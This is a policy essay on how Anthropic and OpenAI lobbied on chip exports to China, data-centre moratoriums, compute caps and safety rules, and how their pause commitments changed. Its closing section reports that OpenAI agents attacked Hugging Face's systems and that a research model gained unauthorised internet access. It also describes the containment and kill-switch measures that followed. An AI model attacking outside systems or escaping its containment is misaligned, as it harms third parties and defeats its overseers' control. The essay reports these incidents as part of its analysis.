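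Amodei made the case much more bluntly after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. In an interview at Davos on 20 January 2026, the day before the House committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act, he said shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" with "incredible national security implications", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He also compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as he did in his essay that month.

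Amodei's comparison of chips to nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the size of the risk, because a nuclear weapon has one use and most accelerators in China will serve chatbots, shopping sites and video apps. The comparison makes more sense to someone who shares his forecast that a data centre full of such chips will soon hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Someone who expects slower progress would see less danger in a few hundred thousand H200s. The bills are milder than his language, since the AI OVERWATCH Act would leave some sales possible.

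### The charge of self-interest

A sceptic can accept everything Chhabra told the Senate and still doubt that it explains Anthropic's lobbying. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose models are often much cheaper to use, and the bills would make it harder for those developers to train and run better models. Nearly all the direct cost would fall on others, because Anthropic doesn't export chips or make equipment. And if Nvidia sells fewer accelerators to China, it may have more to sell to American labs.

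The last advantage is real but easy to exaggerate. The Commerce Department had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators for China by November 2026. If all of them were H200s that Nvidia had not yet made, and a new law stopped the sales, the memory saved would be enough for about 430,000 B300s. If a tenth of those went to data centres that serve Anthropic, it would gain the use of 43,000 accelerators. By comparison, Anthropic has arranged to use up to a million of Google's chips. The true gain would be smaller, since many H200s already exist and American buyers mostly want newer chips.

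The Chip Security Act would not give Anthropic any more chips, except perhaps by discouraging smugglers from buying them. The MATCH Act might raise Anthropic's costs by slowing the growth of Chinese memory makers during a shortage. If world DRAM supply ended up 1 per cent lower, prices would rise by about 8 per cent, assuming demand responds to price as weakly as in the estimate for Apple's purchases from CXMT. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the chip industry needs. These costs are modest and uncertain, so it would be an exaggeration to call the bills a sacrifice for Anthropic.

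Both labs have also sought to limit the use of Chinese models, and their commercial interest here is even more obvious. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI asked for top-tier countries to ban Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. Chhabra proposed voluntary standards for trusted AI and expected them to produce "a stronger preference for transparent American AI models" in allied markets. When American companies published a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, Anthropic was the only major one that did not sign it directly, according to Curi. Amodei responded that he did not oppose open-weight models and that his concern was Chinese AI. This is consistent with Chhabra's testimony, which did not include a call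 for a general ban on open weights. But a preference for American models would help Anthropic sell Claude even if it did not improve safety.

### What Anthropic risked

Supporting the bills cost Anthropic little hardware directly, but it could still have lost hardware by angering the companies and officials it depends on.

Nvidia was the most obvious danger. It had announced an investment in Anthropic and makes the chips that Anthropic rents from Microsoft. In a shortage, it can hurt a customer by supplying new chips to others first, without breaking a contract. Sales of H200s in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, but it cared about the bills because it hoped to sell far more there later. That summer Senator Warren asked whether Huang, Nvidia's CEO, was lobbying senators to kill the bills, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren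 Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, though her question is not evidence that he was.

Anthropic had good protection, though. It could fall back on Google's and Amazon's chips, Nvidia would damage its own investment by withholding chips from the company, and Amodei had been criticising Nvidia's sales to China for months without visible punishment. The timing counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, because it left ITI in early September, when Nvidia still had powerful friends in both parties and the White House, and well before senators were competing to denounce Nvidia.

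Google, an ITI member that supplies Anthropic with chips and owns part of the company, was less likely to cause trouble. A disagreement over a trade association's letter was unlikely to outweigh such a large contract. There is no public sign that Google, Amazon or Microsoft reduced Anthropic's supply because of its position on the bills.

The White House could have done Anthropic more damage. It opposed the bills, and the administration's Commerce Department runs the export controls and decides on exemptions from chip tariffs. But Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so one more disagreement might have hurt it less than it would have hurt a company on good terms with the administration. It could equally have used up whatever goodwill remained, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

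Leaving ITI also meant losing a share in its lobbying on other subjects, a tolerable loss for a company that had spent nearly $2 million on its own lobbying in the previous quarter. A purely self-interested company might have left too, rather than keep paying dues to a group that lobbied against bills the company stood to gain from. The resignation is therefore good evidence that Anthropic cared a lot about the bills, but weaker evidence of why. If 40 per cent of principled labs and 20 per cent of self-interested ones would have resigned in Anthropic's position (again, invented figures), the exit raises the probability that Anthropic acted on principle from 50 to 67 per cent.

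Anthropic made a more costly choice in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted countries. Chhabra told the Senate that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no other frontier developer had gone as far, and that the company had put national security ahead of near-term profit. Chinese-owned firms in Singapore and elsewhere had been paying for Claude, so Anthropic did lose business. The loss was smaller than it looks, because a lab that is short of compute can use the freed capacity to serve other customers, and shutting out Chinese firms also makes it harder for them to copy Claude by training on its answers. Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would have stopped OpenAI and Google from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned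 away.

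## OpenAI's changing position on chip sales to China

OpenAI used to ask for tight limits on chip sales to China as well. In March 2025 it told the White House that China should stay under "strict export controls". By October 2026, supporters of the three chip bills were counting on OpenAI's help, but congressional aides were telling reporters that the company had gone quiet. About three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI backed the effort in Congress. Since March 2025, Nvidia had bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre.

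OpenAI's silence on the bills went against its most direct interests. Like Anthropic, it stood to gain more chips and weaker Chinese competitors if the bills passed. OpenAI has also complained since early 2025 that Chinese developers train their models on its models' answers, and Defense One (2026) described a letter arguing that China can't make effective use of such copying without cutting-edge chips. Since principle and direct interest both favoured the bills, OpenAI probably held back because of its relations with Nvidia or the White House, or because it doubted that chip controls work.

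### From a clear position to one vague line

The March 2025 proposals are OpenAI's clearest statement on chip sales to China. OpenAI had little to lose by asking to keep China shut out, because China was already under strict controls and the administration was not proposing to relax them. OpenAI also used competition with China to support its own requests. Fortune (2025) reported that in the same submission OpenAI argued that strict copyright rules would put American labs at a disadvantage, since China probably had the same data anyway.

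Two months later, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and AMD urged a Senate committee to promote AI chip exports, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. This was consistent with the March proposals, which favoured exports to nearly everyone except China.

In April 2025, the Trump administration barred sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weakened accelerator made for that market, but it reversed the ban in July, according to Brookings. Altman showed the first sign of doubt about chip limits in August. Asked whether it would be reassuring if fewer GPUs reached China, he answered, "My instinct is that doesn't work," according to the Indian news site Asianet Newsable. He also said China would probably build its own factories and chips. He did not propose selling China more, and he said he would love an easy solution. But his doubt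 that limits work gave OpenAI less reason to spend effort on them.

Lehane's October 2025 letter on tax credits also asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) includes the request in its account of how OpenAI's public position softened, but the request is weak evidence of that. Export law covers technical information as well as goods, so a lab may need a licence before it shows a foreign colleague how a model answers questions about nerve agents. A lab could want such rules relaxed and still want Nvidia's chips kept out of China.

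By June 2026, Washington was debating actual chip sales to China. In January the administration had opened the way for Nvidia to sell H200s there, while interest was growing in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thought the two developments sent mixed signals (IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). OpenAI's federal framework from that June had one line on the subject, urging the government to "strengthen export controls", and Stan points out that it did not name China. (The framework is apparently separate from OpenAI's policy agenda of the same month, which does not mention export controls.) Read literally, the line still supports controls, but it leaves unclear whether OpenAI wanted fewer H200s in China, better checks on smuggling or something else.

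Altman had chances to be more specific. In June he met the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who sponsors the MATCH Act, according to Semafor. The meetings came during talks on a national AI law, and OpenAI's broadly worded lobbying reports would not show whether he also raised chips. Amodei was much more open about his lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that he met Senator Warren on 10 February, the day she announced plans for a bill with Senator Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China.

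### What aides and lobbyists told Politico

Politico reported on 20 October 2026 that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip sales to China. According to Stan, Politico's sources were congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of the company's position. One aide said OpenAI's officials "were with us on this" but that their position had become "a bit more fuzzy", and that silence was "doing Nvidia's work for it". Supporters of new chip restrictions planned to attach them to the defence bill after the November elections and had expected OpenAI to help.

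These unnamed sources are more reliable about OpenAI's conduct than about its motives. An aide who works on a chip bill would notice if a company's lobbyists stopped calling. The aide would also want OpenAI back and might hope to embarrass it into returning, which is a reason to discount the sharper remarks. Stan relays only one explanation of motive, from a lobbyist who said "They got the message" and "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." The lobbyist may have heard this from OpenAI or guessed it.

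OpenAI's silence on the chip bills looks deliberate, because it took sides on other legislation in September. It endorsed a plan to require outside reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It also endorsed three bills on biology and biological data, including the Scale Biology Act, according to CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026).

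### Bloomberg's report in November

OpenAI's silence seems to have ended quickly. *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI supported an effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. Bloomberg published the report by the evening of 12 November, Washington time, 23 days after Politico's story.

"An effort in Congress" doesn't specify which legislation OpenAI supports. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills at the time, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a letter or statement naming the ones it supports, then or in early December. The evidence for both its silence and its return therefore comes from press reports. OpenAI's own statements from before and after the gap are a clear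 one in March 2025 and a vague one in June 2026.

In those 23 days, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and they will take control in January. Newspapers then reported allegations of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), from the website Public Trust Tracker, most of the account comes from unnamed officials, and a joint government statement on 17 November confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Prosecutors had announced no charges by the start of December.

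The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates immediately said the allegations had made tighter chip laws more likely. On 12 November, Speaker Johnson said that a consensus for limits was growing. Huang had stepped down by then, according to AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). OpenAI's reported support also became public on 12 November.

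According to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), Huang returned later in the month after Trump vouched for him. He agreed to appear before congressional committees after their leaders threatened subpoenas, and in the first week of December he faced House committees in private and a Senate committee in public.

### Nvidia's shares and its guarantee

Nvidia completed its $30 billion share purchase in February 2026. The purchase gives Nvidia less control over OpenAI than the sum might suggest, because at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion or higher, it buys less than 6 per cent of the company. Nvidia can't take the money back if OpenAI supports a law Nvidia opposes, but it can decline to invest again, which matters because OpenAI raises money often.

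The August agreement is much larger. Stan reports that OpenAI will lease a data centre in Ohio, that Nvidia will be the only chip supplier there, and that Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. At the $50 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier, $105 billion is the full cost of about two gigawatts of data centre capacity. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, calls the arrangement a residual value guarantee, a promise about what something will be worth later.

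Such a guarantee solves a problem for lenders. Somebody has to borrow the money to build the site and fill it with chips. OpenAI's rent repays part of the loan, and the owner recovers the rest by selling the site or finding another tenant when the lease ends. Accelerators lose value quickly, so lenders worry that there will be too little left to sell. The guarantor promises that if the site is worth less than an agreed amount, it will pay

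agreed value − actual value,

up to a maximum. Suppose the owner borrows $100 billion and the rent repays $60 billion of it during the lease. Nvidia has guaranteed that the site will then be worth the remaining $40 billion. If it is worth $25 billion, Nvidia pays $15 billion. If it is worth $45 billion, Nvidia pays nothing. (These figures are invented.) Some guarantees also make the guarantor pay if the tenant leaves early, when most of the loan is still outstanding. The size of the $105 billion maximum suggests that Nvidia's may be of this kind, but that is an inference.

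Nvidia's guarantee helps OpenAI even if Nvidia never has to pay. A lender that would have charged 8 per cent might accept 6.5 per cent if Nvidia guaranteed the loan. On $100 billion, that saves $1.5 billion a year, which the owner can pass on as lower rent. Without a guarantor, the lender might refuse to lend at all. Nvidia agreed to carry this risk nine months after OpenAI's finance chief withdrew her suggestion that the government take on a similar one.

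Nvidia probably had the most leverage before it signed the agreement, when it could still walk away. OpenAI published its vague June framework about two months before the signing, quite possibly while the two companies were negotiating. Nvidia presumably now has to honour the contract whatever OpenAI tells Congress. It still has some influence, because the guarantee covers only the first phase and OpenAI can't get chips from AMD for that site. Nvidia also decides which customers get its newest accelerators first, and a delay would hurt OpenAI badly.

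But Nvidia depends on OpenAI too. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose as much as $135 billion on the shares and the guarantee together, so punishing OpenAI by withholding chips would be expensive. No public document shows that Nvidia asked OpenAI to keep quiet, though it may not have needed to, since its view of the bills is well known in the industry. Brookings puts Nvidia's write-off after the April 2025 ban on the H20, a single product, at $5.5 billion.

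The guarantee may give Nvidia another reason to oppose limits on sales to China. Nvidia will pay out less if the used accelerators sell for a good price when the lease ends, and they would sell for more if Chinese companies were allowed to bid for them.

### Three explanations against the dates

OpenAI may have gone quiet because it feared offending its supplier, because it did not want to oppose the president, or because it had come to doubt chip controls. All three explanations fit the vague framework and the silence that followed. They differ more in how well they explain what came before and after that period.

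| Event | Supplier pressure | Reluctance to oppose Trump | Real change of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear support, March 2025 | Unexpected, since OpenAI already relied on Nvidia | Expected, since it matched government policy | Fits, as the earlier view |
| Altman's doubts, August 2025 | Possible, but a month before Nvidia announced its plan to invest | Expected, a month after Trump relaxed the H20 ban | Expected |
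| One vague line, June 2026 | Expected | Expected | Expected, though a real sceptic might have dropped it |
| Silence on chip bills only, autumn 2026 | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Support returns, 12 November | Only if Nvidia had become less able to retaliate | Only if opposing Trump had become cheaper | Only if OpenAI had learned something new |
| After Huang's return with Trump's support | Silence should resume | Silence should resume, unless Congress keeps the upper hand | Support should last |

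The order of events in 2026 fits well with the idea that OpenAI changed its position under pressure from Nvidia, its supplier. OpenAI's language was vaguer after Nvidia bought its shares, and aides noticed OpenAI's silence after the August agreement. Supplier pressure explains Anthropic's behavior less well, because Nvidia had also promised Anthropic up to $10 billion, yet Anthropic kept lobbying for the bills. But Anthropic had other chips it could use, while OpenAI still relied mostly on Nvidia.

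OpenAI did not always follow Nvidia's lead. In July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, but OpenAI did not (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). This is only weak evidence of independence, because the letter was awkward for any company that sells access to closed models, and none of the signatories sold such access. OpenAI may also have come to agree later, since by September Curi counted only Anthropic as a major holdout.

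OpenAI's contracts with Nvidia are not known to have changed in November, so if they had been enough to keep OpenAI quiet, it should have stayed quiet. The explanation has to rely on Nvidia's sudden weakness. Nvidia was under investigation, without its chief executive and facing angry committees, so it could hardly punish a customer for agreeing with Congress. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that OpenAI had been responding to Nvidia's political strength at least as much as to its money.

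Reluctance to oppose Trump is the explanation that fits OpenAI's positions over the longest period. OpenAI supported strict controls when they were government policy, and Altman expressed doubts soon after the administration began to relax them. By August 2026 the White House opposed the chip bills. When Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, Schumer, Warren and Senator Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi, Roll Call reported. A company campaigning for the bills that week would have appeared to side with the Democrats against the president during a summit.

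Opposing the president had become much less risky by 12 November, although Trump did not turn against Nvidia that month and helped Huang get his job back. Trump's party had just lost Congress. Johnson, a Republican ally, was speaking of a consensus for limits, and OpenAI could join a group of supporters that included many Republicans. Trump's position was also less clear that week than it became later. He had said on 9 November that the FBI was looking into a matter involving Huang, and he had not yet vouched for Huang. The lobbyist's words "at this moment" fit this account because they imply that the company was waiting for a better time.

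Altman's August 2025 remark is the best evidence of a real change of view, because it came before Nvidia announced its plan to invest and long before the Ohio guarantee. OpenAI and Nvidia may already have been talking by then, but his argument was reasonable, and many critics of export controls share it. They argue that if China will soon make good chips of its own, denying it Nvidia's chips mostly speeds that up.

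It is harder to see why someone who believed this would support the bills again in November. The Megaspeed allegations offer one possible reason. If Chinese companies went to the trouble and expense of obtaining smuggled Nvidia chips, Huawei's were evidently not good enough for them, so the controls may have been limiting them after all. The allegations also strengthened the case for checking where chips are. But OpenAI could have made this argument publicly without embarrassment, and it doesn't appear to have done so. It may have sincerely changed its mind twice in fifteen months, but each change would have had to come just as it became convenient.

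Politico's story may have mattered too. OpenAI says advanced AI is a matter of national security, so a report that it had dropped a security measure to please a supplier or a president was embarrassing. That embarrassment could have led OpenAI to reverse itself within weeks, even without the scandal at Nvidia.

On balance, reluctance to oppose Trump is the most convincing of the three explanations, because it needs the fewest extra assumptions. But supplier pressure can't be ruled out. From the summer of 2025 to the autumn of 2026, Nvidia and the president wanted much the same thing on sales to China, so giving way to one looked the same as giving way to the other. Altman's doubts may also have been real, and would have made it easier for him to stay silent for either reason.

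Whether OpenAI feared Nvidia or Trump matters less for judging its commitments. On either explanation, it stopped arguing for a policy it had called for on security grounds when doing so might have harmed the company, and started again once the policy was popular. This account rests mostly on press reports, so it deserves less confidence than a conclusion drawn from signed letters. If the reports are right, OpenAI's support in November is weak evidence of principle, because a purely self-interested company might well have supported the policy by then.

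Knowing the names of the bills would help to show which explanation is right. The AI OVERWATCH Act would reduce Nvidia's sales and give Congress a say over the president's licensing decisions, so a company afraid of Nvidia or the president would be least likely to endorse it. The Chip Security Act would burden Nvidia but take much less power from the president. The MATCH Act mainly affects the makers of chipmaking equipment. It might even help Nvidia by slowing Huawei's suppliers, and it also addresses Altman's point that China will build its own chips. If OpenAI endorsed only the MATCH Act, either pressure from Nvidia or Altman's doubts could explain the choice. If it endorsed the Chip Security Act but not the AI OVERWATCH Act, fear of the president would be a more likely explanation than fear of Nvidia. OpenAI's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2026 is due on 20 January 2027 and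 could list the bills by number, as Anthropic's reports do, but OpenAI has seldom been so specific.

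## Limits on the labs' own computing

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly lobbied on rules that would first bind other companies, such as Nvidia or its Chinese customers. A pause in data-centre construction or a cap on training would bind the labs themselves. Since September 2026 the leaders of both labs have said AI development should slow down. The rules the labs have asked for would make them test, monitor and report on their models, but would not limit how many chips they may buy.

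### Pausing data-centre construction

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would stop companies from building or expanding AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the bill applies to sites above 20 megawatts and would give communities the power to approve projects. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). That would make it harder for American companies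 to move construction abroad.

A company could build a site just under the 20-megawatt threshold and still train a large model. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, 20 megawatts can run 10,000 accelerators, enough to train the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model described earlier in about 104 days. The company could also link several such sites.

The bill would also take little computing from the labs at first, because existing data centres could keep running. If their owners could still replace old chips, a one-gigawatt site that switched from H100s (assumed to use 1.4 kilowatts each) to GB200s would get about 77 per cent more computing from the same electricity. The bill would limit the labs more after two or three years, when they would otherwise have moved into sites they now plan to build.

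The AI Data Center Moratorium Act had nine Democratic co-sponsors in the House (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Portuondo and Davidson thought it was unlikely to advance in the current Congress (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, 2026). Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers.

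States have gone further. On 4 June, New York's legislature approved a one-year halt on permits for large data centres (French 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on new hyperscale centres, the largest kind. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that stricter legislation, apparently the June package, had yet to reach her desk in early December.

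Other states are at earlier stages. Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*). In Washington State, the governor has backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups want a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). Legislators' attitudes have changed quickly. About 11 per cent of the bills from the 2026 sessions offered developers new or larger incentives, compared with 32 per cent in a review a year earlier (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

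Some of these measures could affect the labs directly. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would build data centres in New York and Texas with the cloud company Fluidstack. OpenAI's partners are building a site called Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where lawmakers plan a data centre moratorium bill for 2027 (Davis, 2026, *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*). A moratorium on new projects might spare these sites but block their expansion.

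The federal lobbying reports compared earlier do not mention the moratorium bill, and they do not cover lobbying in state capitals. The labs' preference is still fairly clear from their other requests, since both have asked the federal government for far more power capacity. Early in 2026 both also promised to pay enough of their data centres' energy costs to keep local electricity bills from rising, which addresses one of the objections behind the moratoriums without slowing construction.

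As with memory allocation, a lab that wanted slower AI development could still oppose a moratorium in good conscience, because the moratorium would restrict useful computing as well as frontier training and would not bind China. But these objections support a more precise limit.

### Licensing and capping large training runs

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which developers would need approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled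 Congress.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group, endorsed the bill and said "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. His endorsement shows that at least one employee would accept a much stricter law than the one OpenAI has requested, but it isn't evidence of the company's position.

Another approach is to cap the computing in a single training run. Suppose the cap were 10²⁷ operations. A lab with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it after

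10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. An inspector could check compliance from the number of chips and the length of the run. The disadvantage is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year.

Existing laws use compute thresholds only to decide who must follow safety rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A company may exceed either threshold if it meets the resulting duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets such legal requirements. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

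OpenAI wants American law to depend on capabilities too. That makes sense if the concern is what a model can do, since a small model trained on hacking might be more dangerous than a large one trained on poetry. But a lab usually learns a model's capabilities only during or after training, while an inspector can count chips before training starts.

Even a strict cap on single training runs would not limit the labs' total hardware. A lab that stopped one run at 10²⁷ operations could use the same chips to start another, run experiments or serve customers. To limit total hardware, a government would have to cap the number of chips a company may own or rent, or the electricity those chips use. Neither lab has publicly asked for such a cap.

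### The mandatory rules the labs want

OpenAI's request is the broader of the two. On 9 September Lehane asked Congress to require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports from the few companies that build the most capable systems. He also called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop" and proposed international versions of them. He wrote that safety should come first if a lab could not meet a safety standard without slowing down.

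This is a serious commitment in principle, but Lehane did not propose a threshold that would trigger a slowdown, or a penalty for ignoring one. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among Lehane's requests, but his text describes them as a check that OpenAI already applies before using a model more widely inside the company. That is a weaker position than asking the government to impose them on everyone.

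Anthropic had called for mandatory rules in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted compulsory testing and wanted the government to have legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. At the same time, Amodei published a legislative proposal on model testing and wrote that Anthropic intended to support it with substantial money.

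Anthropic later took a more cautious bill to Congress, and Politico published a confidential draft of it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. A court test protects companies from arbitrary officials, but evidence of an imminent catastrophe may arrive too late to be useful. Even a successful order would stop only one model's release, and the lab would keep its chips and could continue training others.

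The next table sets the labs' public positions beside what each measure would do to their hardware.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Effect on the lab's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on new data centres | No endorsement on record | No endorsement on record | Large after a few years |
| Testing and outside review | Supports | Supports | No limit; uses some computing |
| Power to block a release | Wants standards for when to stop | Supports, with a court test in the draft bill | No direct limit |
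| Common limits on the pace of progress | Supports shared standards | Supports | Might move chips from training to other uses |
| Cap on total computing | No proposal on record | No proposal on record | Large |

Political committees linked to the labs have concentrated on whether the states or the federal government should write the rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that super PACs backed by Brockman and the investment firm a16z are spending heavily to get a national framework that would override state rules. OpenAI itself supports several state laws, which it describes as a route to a national standard. Brockman's donations are not the company's, but a legislator might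 reasonably wonder which position OpenAI's leaders care about more.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and export controls on chips. A lab that wanted only weak regulation would have little reason to fund such a group. However, the group's programme, like Anthropic's own, includes safety rules and limits on Chinese computing but no limit on American computing.

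### An agreed slowdown between countries

Both labs support some international coordination. In September Amodei made it the third step of his plan for pacing AI. According to ABC News, he thought that, of the agreements he described, a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to achieve. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that can build improved versions of itself would be the hardest.

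Amodei compared his proposed limit on how fast models improve to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties limited hardware, largely because each side could count the other's launchers from space. The closest equivalent for AI would be a cap on accelerators or on the power supplied to large data centres. Amodei's limit would be much harder to check, because a government would need access to the labs' research as well as their buildings. His analogy therefore supports a hardware cap better than it supports his own proposal.

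No such agreement exists. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, technology executives urged the United Nations to act. Sanders also wanted a deal with China, modeled on Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. By December, Amodei was much less hopeful that China would agree.

### What the labs promised about pausing

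The labs also made promises about their own conduct, and Anthropic has since weakened its promise considerably. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each requiring stricter precautions than the last. Anthropic said it would temporarily stop training more powerful models if their capabilities grew faster than its precautions improved. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state whose AI development was heading towards catastrophe.

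A revision in October 2024 loosened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to stop. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and a delay now broadly depended on whether Anthropic had a significant lead and the risk was serious. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping Anthropic's training while competitors went ahead would help nobody.

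The new version describes more candidly what Anthropic would probably have done anyway. But Anthropic promises to pause only if it has a significant lead, so the promise will rarely apply in a close race, which is when Anthropic thinks racing is most dangerous. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk, which require it to disclose more but not to give up any hardware.

OpenAI kept more of its original promise. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version required the company to halt development of a model that reached a critical level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also added an escape clause similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided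 it announced the change publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again, to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. A regulator could enforce this as a licence condition without setting a compute limit.

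### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's framework had its first serious test that summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 7 August OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Many Astra workloads also stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems, but some continued.

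A second pause followed within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then moved frontier training offline. It also installed a system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now uses its strongest models to search for ways out of the containment, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

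These pauses are the best evidence that either lab will slow down even when doing so hurts it. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and no law required it to stop. But both pauses followed security failures at OpenAI, and a company that cared only about its reputation and legal liability might well have stopped too. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that every lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

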